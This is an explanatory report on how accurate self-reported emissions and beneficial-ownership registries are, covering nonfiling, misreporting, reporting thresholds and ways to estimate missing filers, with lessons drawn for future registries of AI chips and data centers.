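# The accuracy of self-reported corporate registries: evidence from emissions and ownership reporting, and its use for registries of AI chips and data centers

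## What self-reported registries are and how they go wrong

A self-reported registry is an official record whose entries come from the companies it describes. Governments keep them for factory emissions, toxic chemicals, company owners and much else. Regulators use them to set limits and charge for pollution, and residents can use them to learn what a nearby plant puts into the air. A registry may work well for one purpose and fail at another, so a single error rate is seldom enough to judge it. The same would be true of a compute registry, which is an official record of AI chips, the data centers that hold them, or both.

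### Five systems

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) collects yearly figures from large industrial sites and from suppliers of fuels and industrial gases. Congress ordered it in 2008, and data collection began in 2010 (ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*). About 8,200 emitters report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). For most of them, no payment depends on the figure. Carbon storage is an exception. A coalition that campaigns for it, quoted in NTD's *EPA Moves to Repeal Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reporting Rules*, regards the reports as inseparable from a federal tax credit for stored carbon dioxide. A charge on methane from oil and gas sites would have been another exception, but Congress disapproved the rule for it in March 2025 (EPA, *Rulemaking Notices for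 GHG Reporting*). EPA has proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories, and the proposal was still pending in mid-October 2026 (Jones 2026, *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*).

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Facilities in manufacturing, metal mining, power generation and some other industries tell EPA and state officials each year how much of each listed chemical they released, recycled, burned for energy or treated. The list covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, and EPA (2025) counted more than 21,000 facilities in the preliminary data for 2024. No payment depends on the amounts reported, and the program works through publicity. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*, this gives companies a strong incentive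 to improve, but it also gives them a reason to report lower amounts. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers as a Cornerstone of Global Chemicals Management* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 50 countries and regions that now have registers of this type.

Operators in the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) can save money by underreporting their emissions. The system has applied to power stations and heavy industry since 2005, was later extended to aviation and shipping, and covers around 40% of the bloc's emissions, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action*. Operators monitor their emissions under a plan approved by a national authority. By 31 March, they send that authority a report on the previous year, which a private verification firm has checked. By 30 September, they must surrender one allowance for each tonne, according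 to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. If they don't, they face a penalty of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation. Allowances traded above €60 for much of 2026, S&P Global reported. At that price, an operator that left 50,000 tonnes out of its report would gain about €3 million. Operators that receive free allowances can also gain from underreporting, because they can sell any allowances they don't surrender.

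The UK register of people with significant control (PSC register) lists the individuals who ultimately own or control companies, usually those with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Since 2016, most UK companies have had to report these people to Companies House, the government's registrar of companies. Anyone can search the register. The name a company files doesn't change how much money it owes, but an owner who is hiding assets from creditors, tax officials or the police may have a lot at stake.

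The US Corporate Transparency Act (CTA), which became law in January 2021, set up a similar register that the public cannot see. From January 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. Here too, no payment depends on what a company reports. In March 2025 the bureau exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there had to report.

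### Why governments ask the companies

A factory can usually calculate its yearly emissions from the fuel bills, production logs and laboratory tests it already keeps. An inspector who measures a chimney's emissions for a day learns little about the rest of the year. Ownership is even harder to observe from outside, because an agreement for one person to hold shares for another may exist only in a private contract or a spoken promise.

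Inspecting every company would also take a lot of staff. If one full audit took a team a week, auditing the GHGRP's 8,200 reporters every year would take about 170 teams, and auditing the UK's more than five million companies would take over 100,000. A reporting duty moves most of that work to the companies, and the state pays for a database and whatever checks it chooses to make. Without reports, officials can only estimate. Governments set the first caps in the EU's ETS using estimates, and the European Commission acknowledges that those caps exceeded actual emissions.

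In a self-reported registry, the party doing the measuring often has a stake in the result. An ETS operator gains from reporting a low figure, and a TRI facility does too because a low figure helps its reputation. A company claiming a tax credit for stored carbon dioxide gains from a high figure. When little depends on the entry, a company has less reason to lie but also less reason to make sure the entry is accurate.

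### The kinds of error

Nonfiling occurs when a company that is legally required to report sends no report. It is hard to see in the data because a company that illegally fails to report looks the same as one too small to be required to report. The notes to EPA's *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* warn that other nearby facilities may be releasing toxic chemicals but are not required to report, or have not yet reported.

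Misreporting means filing a report that is wrong. Some errors concern the reporting boundary, the rule that determines which sites, equipment or persons belong in a report. For example, a refinery might leave out a boiler house that a contractor runs on the refinery's land. A company might name only its parent company as its owner when the law requires it to name the human being at the end of the ownership chain.

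Other reports draw the right boundary but use a poor method. Many sites estimate their emissions instead of measuring them. They multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, which is a standard figure for the emissions per unit of that activity. The factor may be out of date or describe a different kind of furnace. Another method, the mass balance, counts as released any material that entered the site and cannot otherwise be accounted for. For example, a plant might buy 1,000 tonnes of solvent, record 990 tonnes as leaving in its products and report the remaining 10 as released. If the product figure is 1% too high, the true release is about 20 tonnes, twice what the plant reported. The same error would distort a smaller release even more. Peng and colleagues describe a survey of Japanese factories in which Masahiro Oguchi's team found that mass-balance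 estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. The team also judged 30–40% of all the data questionable because the factories had used outdated or unsuitable emission factors.

Clerical mistakes can be very large. TRI takes dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds, in grams and every other chemical in pounds, so a clerk who enters dioxins in pounds understates the release about 450-fold. Stale entries, which were correct when filed, affect ownership registers most. If a shareholder sells their shares and nobody tells the registrar, the old name stays. Annual emissions reports at least replace last year's figure with a new one.

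False filing means knowingly misreporting. Jofre and Knobel (2025) point out in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* that it can survive routine checks, because these look for gaps and contradictions within one company's record, and a falsehood repeated consistently across several companies creates neither.

The line between a false filing and a poor method is not always clear. GHGRP reporters can generally choose among several permitted methods and may change methods between years or within a year, according to EPA's *What is the GHGRP?*. A company that tries each permitted method and files the lowest result has not lied, but if many companies do this, the national figure will be too low. An outsider who sees only the low figure cannot tell whether it results from the choice of method, an honest mistake, or fraud.

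### Coverage, bias and scatter

For a registry of quantities, two numbers determine how close the total comes to the truth. Coverage is the share of the true total that belongs to those who file. Bias is error that leans one way on average. Then:

reported total ÷ true total = coverage × (1 + average bias of filers)

The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. Coverage is the filers' true emissions divided by everyone's true emissions, and one plus the bias is the filers' reported emissions divided by their true emissions. When the two are multiplied, the filers' true emissions cancel, leaving reported emissions divided by everyone's true emissions. If filers account for 90% of true emissions and under-report by 20%, the registry shows 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of true emissions. An official who knows that non-filers emit the other 10% and scales the total up to include them still gets only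 80%.

The average has to weight each filer by its size. If one plant emits 910 tonnes and reports 20% too little, and nine plants emit 10 tonnes each and report correctly, the simple average of the ten errors is −2%, but the reported total is short by 18%.

If a registry's total is 72% of true emissions, the companies that file could equally be reporting accurately but account for only 72% of emissions, or account for all emissions but under-report them by 28%. A government would address the first problem by finding missing companies or lowering its reporting threshold, and the second by improving measurement. Missing companies and over-reporting can also cancel out, which hides both problems. If the companies that file account for 80% of emissions and over-report by 25%, the total is exactly right.

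A registry can have low coverage even when every company obeys the law. By design, GHGRP reports from individual sites account for about half of US emissions, and adding suppliers' reports raises the program's coverage to 85–90%, according to EPA. In a more extreme case cited by Peng and colleagues, facility reports to Japan's register made up about 0.1% of the country's estimated mercury emissions to air, so their total would be useless as a national figure even if every report were exact.

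Scatter is error that differs from report to report and may cancel in the total. If N sites of equal size each have an independent percentage error of typical size s, the typical percentage error of their sum is s divided by the square root of N. With 8,200 sites and errors of 50% either way, the total would be off by only about half a percent. Real sites vary widely in size, so a few large ones dominate the total and the errors cancel less. If 100 sites made up nearly the whole total, the same errors would leave it about 5% off. Errors don't cancel when many sites share the same mistake. If a thousand power stations use the same faulty emission factor, they are all wrong in the same direction, and adding another thousand that use it does not reduce the percentage error.

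So a registry's total can be accurate even when its individual entries are not. If two plants each emit 100 tonnes, but one reports 50 and the other 150, the national total is correct while people living beside either plant get the wrong figure. If every plant instead under-reports by the same 20%, the total is too low, but a buyer or journalist can still rank the plants correctly from dirtiest to cleanest. TRI, which Congress meant for communities, depends on accurate individual entries. The EU ETS needs both accurate entries and an accurate total, because each operator pays based on its own figure while the cap applies to the sum.

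### Tonnes, names and the need for a benchmark

A report of 95 tonnes when the truth is 100 is accurate enough for most purposes, but a name is either right or wrong. If a company names a nominee, someone who lends a name to the real owner, the entry is wrong even if the rest of the form is correct, and a mistake about one company doesn't offset a mistake about another. A version of the formula still applies, except that overstatement can't make up for gaps. If 90% of companies file and 80% of those name the right person, the register gives the true owner of 72% of companies. But that percentage may be the wrong measure, because a register that is right about 99 companies in 100 is of little use to an investigator if the people under investigation own the remaining one. A compute registry would have to meet both standards, since it would record how many chips there are and who holds them.

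Measuring error also requires a benchmark, another source for what the entry should have been, and benchmarks have errors too. If the true total is 100 and a registry shows 72, the registry looks 65% complete against a benchmark that is 10% too high and 80% complete against one that is 10% too low. Sometimes the benchmark measures something different from the registry. Peng and colleagues compared TRI's air releases of six chemicals with the National Emissions Inventory, EPA's broader estimate, which also covers vehicles, fires and small sources. They found TRI consistently lower, except for mercury in 2008, and attributed this mainly to the difference in scope, not to bad reporting.

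Their second comparison comes closer to testing the reports. They divided the mercury that coal-fired power plants reported to TRI by the heat content of the fuel the plants burned, taken from a separate EPA database, and compared the results with what advanced mercury controls achieve. After 2009, some plants' results were below the published range for those controls, which suggests that the plants reported too little. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two databases had no common identifier for the whole period and the researchers paired each TRI facility with the nearest power plant within 5 kilometers. If that was the wrong plant, a small plant's mercury could be divided by a large plant's fuel, and an accurate report would look impossibly low. Peng and colleagues present the figures as indications about the whole distribution, not about single plants.

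A benchmark may also use data from the registry it is supposed to test. EPA has used GHGRP data to compile the national greenhouse gas inventory, as Chemnick notes, so some of the agreement between the two comes from shared data. The problem is worse for ownership registers, because no instrument can measure who owns a company. Checks usually compare these registers with banks' customer records, and several countries require banks to report discrepancies. A discrepancy shows that at least one record is wrong but not which one, and a match may only mean that the company gave the same information to both.

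## Deciding who must report and what counts as one facility or owner

Depending on the law, the reporting boundary may cover a single boiler, a fenced site or everything a company runs in a region. The boundary affects who must report, because it determines what counts toward the threshold, the size below which no report is due.

### Where a facility ends

For most GHGRP reporters, a facility is everything that emits greenhouse gases on adjoining land under common ownership or common control. Under EPA's *Section 98.6 of Subpart A*, two plots adjoin even if a public road runs between them. A hospital with four buildings on such land is one facility, according to a help page for reporters, *Can you please describe what constitutes a facility?*. But if one firm runs a coal mine and an unrelated firm on the same site runs the equipment that turns the mine's methane into energy, they are two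 facilities, according to another help page, *What is the definition of facility as it relates to mines*.

Oil and gas wells are scattered, and few would reach the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold alone. eCFR's *§ 98.238 Definitions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, therefore counts as one facility all the wells and production equipment that one company owns or operates in a single hydrocarbon basin, a geological province that can contain many oil fields. The pipelines and compressors that gather the gas form a separate facility, even if the same company owns them. If a company's wells in a basin emit 15,000 tonnes and its gathering lines emit another 15,000, it doesn't have to report either facility, because each is below the threshold.

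The EU ETS defines its reporting unit, the installation, by equipment. The directive's definition, quoted in the online guide *Installation*, covers a stationary technical unit that carries out a listed activity, plus any directly associated activity on the site that has a technical connection to it and could affect emissions. Deciding how far an installation extends takes judgment. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the fuel store of a Dutch coal-fired power station, where coal was heating up by itself, was part of the installation. In 2025 the Commission was still explaining, in a notice published on EUR-Lex, when several installations should count as one facility.

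### How big is big enough

Some US industries must report to the GHGRP whatever their size. Most others report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. A site that only burns fuel reports only if its equipment can also burn at least 30 million Btu of fuel an hour, about 8.8 megawatts, according to eCFR. EPA (2018) presumes that sites with less capacity are below the emissions threshold, so they don't have to calculate their emissions. This presumption loses little accuracy, because a gas boiler of that size running at full capacity all year emits about 14,000 tonnes, and one burning ordinary coal emits just under 25,000. The capacity test leaves out portable equipment and emergency generators, which matters for data centers because many own dozens of backup generators.

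Larger sites have to estimate their emissions to find out whether they must report them. If a plant emits 27,000 tonnes but its method underestimates by 10%, it will calculate 24,300 tonnes and may conclude in good faith that it falls below the reporting threshold. The registry would then omit all 27,000 tonnes. If the plant emitted 40,000 tonnes, it would still report, and the same 10% error would omit only 4,000.

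The EU avoids this problem for fuel-burning plants by basing the threshold on capacity. *Annex I* (2003) of the emissions trading directive set it at 20 megawatts of rated thermal input, the rate at which equipment can take in fuel energy, and added together the capacities that one operator had on the same site. Since 2013, units below 3 megawatts have not counted toward the threshold, but once a site passes it, its report generally has to include them. A 20-megawatt gas plant could emit about 35,000 tonnes in a year if it ran constantly. It still has to report in a year when it hardly runs, so the system collects some very small figures, but an operator can't avoid reporting by underestimating its emissions.

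The 2003 text did not settle what a "combustion installation" was. From 2005 to 2007, some governments read the phrase broadly, while others left out some or all flares, petrochemical crackers, rock wool furnaces and steel rolling mills. A furnace owner could owe allowances in one country and none in another. The European Commission issued guidance in 2005 for the trading period that began in 2008, and 16 countries widened their coverage as a result. *Estimate of historical emissions for stationary installations* (Graichen, Cludius and Gores, 2017) gives the missing emissions for each country. They come to about 39 million tonnes for 2005, 11 million of them in Germany. This total excludes Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, whose figures also include sites that had temporarily opted out. The system then covered roughly two billion tonnes a year, so the effect on the total was about 2%.

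Changes in scope also distort trends. Reported emissions under the ETS fell by 15% between 2005 and 2014. When Graichen and colleagues added estimates for the countries, gases and sites that joined during that period, the fall was about 28%.

TRI thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a facility handles, not how much it releases. A facility in a listed industry must report if it has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A workshop that uses 9,900 pounds of a cleaning solvent and lets all of it evaporate files nothing, while a plant that processes 30,000 pounds in sealed equipment and loses one pound must report. The thresholds apply to each chemical separately, so a workshop that uses 9,000 pounds each of two solvents is also exempt.

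For persistent poisons, such thresholds have to be very low to catch much. The US threshold for mercury is 10 pounds, while Japan's is a tonne, 220 times as high. Japan's register also covers only businesses with at least 21 employees, as Peng and colleagues report. Much of the mercury that reaches the air comes from traces in coal, ore and waste. If coal contains 0.1 grams of mercury per tonne, a power station reaches the US threshold by burning about 45,000 tonnes of it, but reaches Japan's only by burning 10 million tonnes, more than most power stations burn in a year. This helps explain why Japanese facility reports captured only about 0.1% of estimated mercury emissions to air, a gap that Peng and colleagues attribute to differences in coverage. Japan's thresholds for benzene and trichloroethylene are lower than the American ones. Even so, a study of xylene, toluene and ethylbenzene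 in Tokyo found that most emissions came from sources too small to report, such as small businesses and households.

### Two boilers, counted four ways

Suppose two gas boilers stand on opposite sides of a public road. Each has a capacity of 18 megawatts, and nothing else on either plot emits greenhouse gases. The number of reports required depends on who owns the boilers, how hard they run and which law applies. In the table, "unrelated companies" means that neither company controls the other and the boilers have no technical connection.

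| Ownership and yearly emissions | GHGRP | EU ETS |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 26,000 tonnes per boiler | One report | One report |
| Unrelated companies, 26,000 tonnes per boiler | Two reports | No report |
| One company, 12,000 tonnes per boiler | No report | One report |
| Unrelated companies, 13,000 tonnes per boiler | No report | No report |

In the second row, each boiler is above the GHGRP's emissions threshold but below the EU's capacity threshold. In the third, the boilers together emit 24,000 tonnes, just below the GHGRP's threshold, but their combined capacity of 36 megawatts is well above the EU's threshold of 20. If one company bought both boilers in the last row, the GHGRP would receive a new report of 26,000 tonnes, and the registry's total would rise even though actual emissions had not.

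### Lawful gaps and wrongful ones in the San Joaquin Basin

The largest measured discrepancy comes from California. Finnegan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Methane Emissions from Oil Fields in the Central Valley of CA*, measured methane from 172 wells in two oil fields near Bakersfield. They focused on casinghead gas, which comes up with the oil and which some operators vent at the wellhead to relieve pressure. They combined the measurements with a survey of which wells had equipment to collect the gas, and estimated that the fields' 2,064 active wells emitted 9,370 tonnes of methane a year (95% confidence interval 8,170 to 10,590). GHGRP reports for 2023 showed 61 tonnes from vented casinghead gas in the entire San Joaquin Basin, of which the two fields are a small part. One of the highest-emitting wells in the study released around 6 kilograms an hour, which would be about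 53 tonnes if it continued for a year.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap this large. An earlier survey with mobile instruments estimated total methane emissions from the two fields at 4,120 tonnes a year. That is less than half the new estimate but still nearly 70 times the reported figure for the basin.

Finnegan and colleagues do not say how much of the missing methane lay lawfully outside the reporting boundary, but the reporting threshold gives a rough limit. For 2023 reports, EPA counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an operator that emitted nothing else had to report once its wells in the basin released 1,000 tonnes of methane. The threshold could explain the whole gap only if about ten operators shared these two fields, each stayed below that level, and each emitted very little carbon dioxide. But heavy-oil producers in California commonly burn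 gas to make steam, which they inject to loosen the oil, so the threshold probably isn't the whole explanation. Finnegan and colleagues withhold the operators' identities, so an outsider cannot use the study to work out which operators had to report.

Operators that did report may have used a method that assumes little venting. They may also have reported some of the gas under another heading, because the federal category for this kind of vented gas excludes anything reported elsewhere, such as gas from storage tanks. The 61 tonnes would then understate what the companies told EPA about these wells, though the basin's total could still be right.

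An older comparison also suggests that thresholds are only part of the problem. The National Academies' *Improving Characterization of Anthropogenic Methane Emissions in the United States* (2018) cites an estimate that 25% of gas transmission and storage sites reported to the GHGRP in 2012 and accounted for about 15% of modeled emissions. A threshold should select the larger emitters, so the reporting sites should have accounted for more than 25% of emissions.

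Coverage is the share of true emissions that the law requires companies to report, multiplied by the share of those emissions that belongs to companies that file. If the law applies to 60% of a basin's methane and the companies that file account for 90% of that, coverage is 54%. Perfect enforcement could raise coverage to 60%, but any further increase would require a lower reporting threshold or a wider boundary.

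### Who counts as an owner

Under the Companies Act, which governs the PSC register, a person is registrable if they meet any of five tests. The first four are holding more than 25% of a company's shares, holding more than 25% of its votes, being able to appoint or remove most of its board, and otherwise having significant influence or control over it. The fifth covers people who control a trust or partnership that meets one of the other tests. Under the CTA, a beneficial owner is someone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Senior officers automatically have substantial control, as does anyone who can appoint or remove them, can choose most of the board, or has substantial influence over the company's important decisions.

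If four people each own exactly a quarter of a company, all of them are beneficial owners under the American law, which counts anyone who owns at least 25%, but none of them passes the British share test, which requires more than 25%. Unless one of them has some other form of control, the company correctly tells Companies House that it has no registrable person.

A chain of companies can also keep a large shareholder off the register. The British rules trace shares through a holding company only to someone with a majority stake in it. Suppose a foreign holding company owns all of a British company, and the holding company's largest shareholder has a 49% stake. That shareholder has nearly half the economic interest in the British company but doesn't meet the share test. They would still have to be registered if they controlled the British company in practice.

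In 2019, Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates corruption, counted 336,224 companies on the register that stated they had no beneficial owner. The group noted that this is legal if no individual owns more than 25%. The count therefore includes companies with widely spread ownership, companies that misunderstood the tests and companies that were hiding someone. All of them made the same statement, and Global Witness did not estimate how many of the statements were false.

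Companies can rarely give this answer under the CTA, because nearly all of them have a senior officer to name, but that officer may be a hired manager with no stake in the business. The CTA exempts companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US sales, on the reasoning that large companies are harder to use as anonymous shells.

### Splitting to stay below a threshold

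Reporting thresholds give companies and shareholders a reason to split their holdings. A plant's owner could sell one of its boilers to a contractor, or a shareholder with 40% could move half the shares to a spouse. The rules address some of this. Under the GHGRP, a boiler sold to a sister company still counts as part of the plant because both remain under common control, and the basin rule for oil and gas also counts leased and contracted equipment. On the PSC register, shares that the spouse holds on the first owner's behalf still count as the first owner's, and if the couple have agreed to vote together, each counts as holding the full 40%. These two PSC rules work only if someone discloses the arrangement.

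None of the figures above shows that companies split sites or shareholdings on purpose. The usual statistical sign would be a cluster of companies just below a threshold and a shortage just above it. Emissions registries are a poor place to look for this pattern, since most sites below the threshold never appear in them. Permit records of boiler capacity would be a better source for the EU's 20-megawatt rule. In Britain, researchers could search companies' shareholder lists for holdings of exactly 25%, but four founders might hold a quarter each simply because they split the company equally. The Global Witness count is weak evidence for the same reason. It gives only an upper limit on how many companies could have been using that particular answer to hide an owner in 2019, and the true number could be anywhere below it.

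## Companies that never file and how to estimate their number

An inspector who doubts a filed report can ask for the fuel bills behind it, but if a company never files, officials may not know it exists. By March 1990, EPA's regional offices had identified 403 facilities that had failed to file a required Toxic Release Inventory (TRI) report. EPA and the states estimated the true number at 10,000 or more, according to Peach (1991), *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. By that estimate, EPA had found at most about 4% of the non-filers.

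Nonfiling can also be partial. When EPA reviewed the data at 27 facilities that did report, it found that some had reported certain chemicals but omitted others they were required to report.

### Matching against a fuller list

Officials can look for companies that never filed by checking the registry against another record that names everyone who should have, such as tax, land, permit or business records. The best-documented case is the UK's Register of Overseas Entities, which opened in August 2022. Foreign companies that own land in the UK must tell Companies House who their beneficial owners are, and existing owners had until 31 January 2023 to register. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the register with HM Land Registry's list of overseas companies that own property in England and Wales. In August 2023, 5,500 owners on the land list had no match on the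 register.

Some of them were breaking no law. About 300 had bought before 1999, when the duty to register begins, and up to 800 may have sold all their land but remained on the land list. Others had registered under a slightly different spelling. The two lists share no identification number, so the researchers had to match company names by computer. To see how often this failed, they searched the register by hand for a random 100 of the unmatched owners and found 13. At that rate, about 700 of the 5,200 owners left after removing the pre-1999 buyers were registered but missed (95% confidence interval 400 to 1,100).

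About 3,400 to 4,900 companies had unlawfully failed to register, or 12–17% of the overseas companies that own property in England and Wales. The low estimate uses the largest allowance for each problem, while the high estimate uses almost no allowance for outdated records or missed matches. The true number could be below 3,400, because some owners may have dissolved without disposing of their land, and Advani and colleagues could not count those.

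The estimate also depends on the date of the comparison. The register held 19,790 companies the day after the deadline and 28,897 six months later, so an estimate made in February would have counted thousands of late filers as missing. By March 2026 the register held 33,140 companies, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). The increase of about 4,200 since August 2023 is close to the estimated number of missing companies, but some of the added companies will have been new buyers rather than late filers.

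Land records make an unusually good benchmark because registration protects buyers' title, so buyers want to register. Being on most other lists brings only fees or inspections.

### Surveying a sample

Often no list shows exactly which companies must file, but officials can visit a random sample from a broader list, such as all metalworking firms in a state. If they visit 400 firms and find that 60 were legally required to report and 18 of those never did, the estimated rate of nonfiling is 30%. With only 60 relevant firms, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either way would take more than 2,100 visits, because most of the firms visited don't have to report.

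Ordinary inspection records are a poor basis for estimating how many companies never file, because inspectors go where they expect to find violations. Advani and colleagues recommend that Companies House follow the UK tax authority in running both targeted checks to catch offenders and random checks to measure how common offending is.

GAO's estimate for TRI had a weaker basis than a random survey. GAO used data from 39 states to estimate that at least 36% of the facilities that owed a report for 1988 had not filed. Many state officials thought the rate in their own state was higher, and some put it well above 50%. Just over 19,000 facilities reported, so a rate of 36% implies that about 10,700 failed to file. This is consistent with the figure of at least 10,000, but both numbers rely on information from the states, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

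A statistical model can sometimes correct for the way inspectors choose their targets. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, applied one to Minnesota facilities in 1991. Their method, detection-controlled estimation, assumes that a violation is recorded only when the law covers the facility, the facility fails to comply, and somebody notices. If inspectors have caught 3% of covered facilities, the true violation rate is 15% if they catch one violator in five, and 30% if they catch one in ten. Nobody observes the violators who escape, so the model has to infer the chance of detection from the characteristics of the facilities, and any error in that inference carries over to the estimated violation rate.

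### Comparing two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works with two incomplete lists of companies. If n1 companies are on the first list, n2 on the second and m on both, the estimated total N is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

The formula treats the second list as a sample of all companies. The share of that sample that is also on the first list, m/n2, should be about the same as the share of all companies on the first list, n1/N. Setting the two shares equal and solving for N gives the formula.

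Suppose 800 workshops report their solvent use to a registry, 500 hold fire permits for storing solvent, and 400 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000 workshops. The two lists together contain 900 different workshops, so about 100 are on neither. About 200 of the estimated 1,000 never filed with the registry.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a company neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Companies that evade both lists violate this assumption. If another 300 workshops avoid both the registry and the fire inspector, n1, n2 and m don't change, so the estimate stays at 1,000. The true total is 1,300, and the number of nonfilers is 500 instead of 200. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, because an owner who ignores one official duty is more likely to ignore another. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance,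 which raises m and lowers N.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If a computer misses 40 of the 400 true matches because of spelling, m falls to 360 and the estimated total rises to 1,111. This 10% matching error raises the estimated number of nonfilers by more than half, from 200 to 311. The estimate can therefore be too low because evaders avoid both lists, or too high because names are misspelled.

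Companies can avoid appearing on a list more easily than they can avoid a physical search. In Pennsylvania, a project to find undocumented oil and gas wells flew drones over small areas of three counties and identified 250 wells, which state officials were checking on the ground in 2025. Aerial images could similarly help find unreported data centers.

### Pennsylvania's oil and gas wells

Operators in Pennsylvania must inspect each working well every quarter and report once a year on its condition, including any escaping gas. *Reported Methane Emissions from Active Oil and Gas Wells in Pennsylvania, 2014-2018* (Ingraffea, Wawrzynek and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 589,175 of these reports. The reports covered an average of 62,483 wells, or 47% of those in the state. Reported methane emissions were about 22,100 tonnes a year, and the paper estimated 55,600 tonnes for all wells. Scaling up by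 the number of wells alone would give about 47,000 tonnes, so the estimate depends on assumptions about the unreported wells.

The 47% figure overstates compliance because about half of the wells with reports had no actual measurement, for reasons such as the operator being unable to reach the site, according to EHN's *Oil and gas methane emissions in US are at least 15% higher*. But the figure may also miss some operators that did file. A spokesman for the state's Department of Environmental Protection told EHN that small operators often file on paper and that staff have to type the reports in, so the database may be missing some reports that the department received.

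The share of wells covered by reports has since risen. Reports for 2024 covered 76% of conventional wells, the older and generally shallower kind, according to department figures published in June 2025 in PA Environment Digest's *DEP* (2025). But only 638 of the 4,952 owners filed them. Those 638 had about 122 wells each, while the 4,314 who didn't file averaged fewer than six. For 2025, reports covered 76% of conventional wells and 99.8% of unconventional (mostly shale gas) wells, although fewer than 10% of all operators had filed, according to department testimony in the Pennsylvania House Environmental and Natural Resource Protection Committee's *Methane Emissions from The Oil and Gas Industry* (2026).

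Compliance was more lopsided under a newer requirement. From June 2025, owners also had to report on the equipment and controls they use to limit emissions of methane and other gases. By November, 32 of about 4,960 conventional owners had done so, compared with 116 of 126 shale gas owners, according to PA Environment Digest's *DEP* (2025).

### How many are missing and how much they hold

In each of these cases, the missing companies' share of the total is smaller than their share of the filers.

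| Registry | Share of companies or owners missing | Share of the total they hold |
|---|---|---|
| UK Register of Overseas Entities, August 2023 | 12–17% | 6–9% of properties |
| Pennsylvania well condition, conventional, 2024 | 87% | 24% of wells |
| Pennsylvania emission controls, conventional, 2025 | 99% | 64% of wells |
| Pennsylvania emission controls, shale gas, 2025 | 8% | 1% of facilities |

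Brehm and Hamilton found the same tendency in Minnesota, where violating facilities were generally small and released or transferred small amounts of toxic chemicals. The 36% of facilities missing from TRI in 1988 therefore probably accounted for much less than 36% of releases, though GAO did not estimate their share.

The number of missing wells or properties is only a rough guide to how much information a registry is missing. A few wells emit a disproportionate share of the methane. In the Pennsylvania reports, about 7% of wells had either a measurable flow of gas from the space around the production pipe or a flow that the operator called "not readily measurable". If the missing 24% of wells leaked three times as much on average as the others, they would account for almost half of the methane. Nobody has measured that ratio, but an owner who has stopped filing may also have stopped maintaining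 the wells. Similarly, the properties missing from the overseas register could be a small share of the total and still include the ones that investigators are looking for.

### Ignorance or evasion

Peach told the Senate that many of the missing TRI facilities were either unaware of the rules or ignoring them. Brehm and Hamilton tested both explanations and found that characteristics linked to ignorance predicted violations better than those linked to evasion. However, small size fits both explanations, because a small firm is less likely to have a lawyer who knows the rules but also less likely to attract an inspector, so it has less to fear from breaking them. Their model estimates the chance of detection separately, but this helps distinguish ignorance from evasion only if the estimate is accurate.

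Some of the other evidence fits well with ignorance as a reason companies don't file. Facilities sometimes bought a listed chemical under a trade name and didn't realize they had to report it. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection published a video guide to its new emissions form in September 2025, three months after the first deadline, according to its presentation (2025). Well owners had known since late April that they would have to file, but many have only a few wells and no staff for paperwork.

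That explanation is less convincing for larger operators. To exclude homeowners with a well on their property, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection (2022) looked only at operators with 11 or more conventional wells. Between 2017 and 2021, an average of 59% of them filed no well-condition report each year, and another 12% filed late. The rate hardly changed over the five years, even though the department cited operators for this violation 1,773 times.

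Some owners also had a financial motive not to file, because Pennsylvania requires them to plug abandoned wells, which is expensive. A well counts as abandoned if it has produced nothing for 12 months, unless the state has granted it inactive status, so an honest production report can trigger this requirement. If the owner files nothing, the department lacks that evidence. Of the conventional wells with no production report for 2024, 83% were exempt from the bond that would otherwise help pay for plugging. This pattern is consistent with evasion, but the exemption covers wells drilled before April 1985, and owners of such old wells may also be the least familiar with the rules.

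A registry can send reminders, at little cost, to separate owners who don't know they must file from those who choose not to. Owners who file after a letter probably didn't know or had forgotten, while those who ignore several letters that provably reached them can no longer claim they didn't know. Clear forms and direct mailings should work better than heavier fines for the first group, because a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard of the duty. The second group will respond only if the consequences of not filing are worse than those of filing. The overseas register achieves this without having to find the owners first, since an unregistered company cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against its land. Owners who didn't know about the register will learn of it when they try to sell, but those who plan to keep the property can put off registering.

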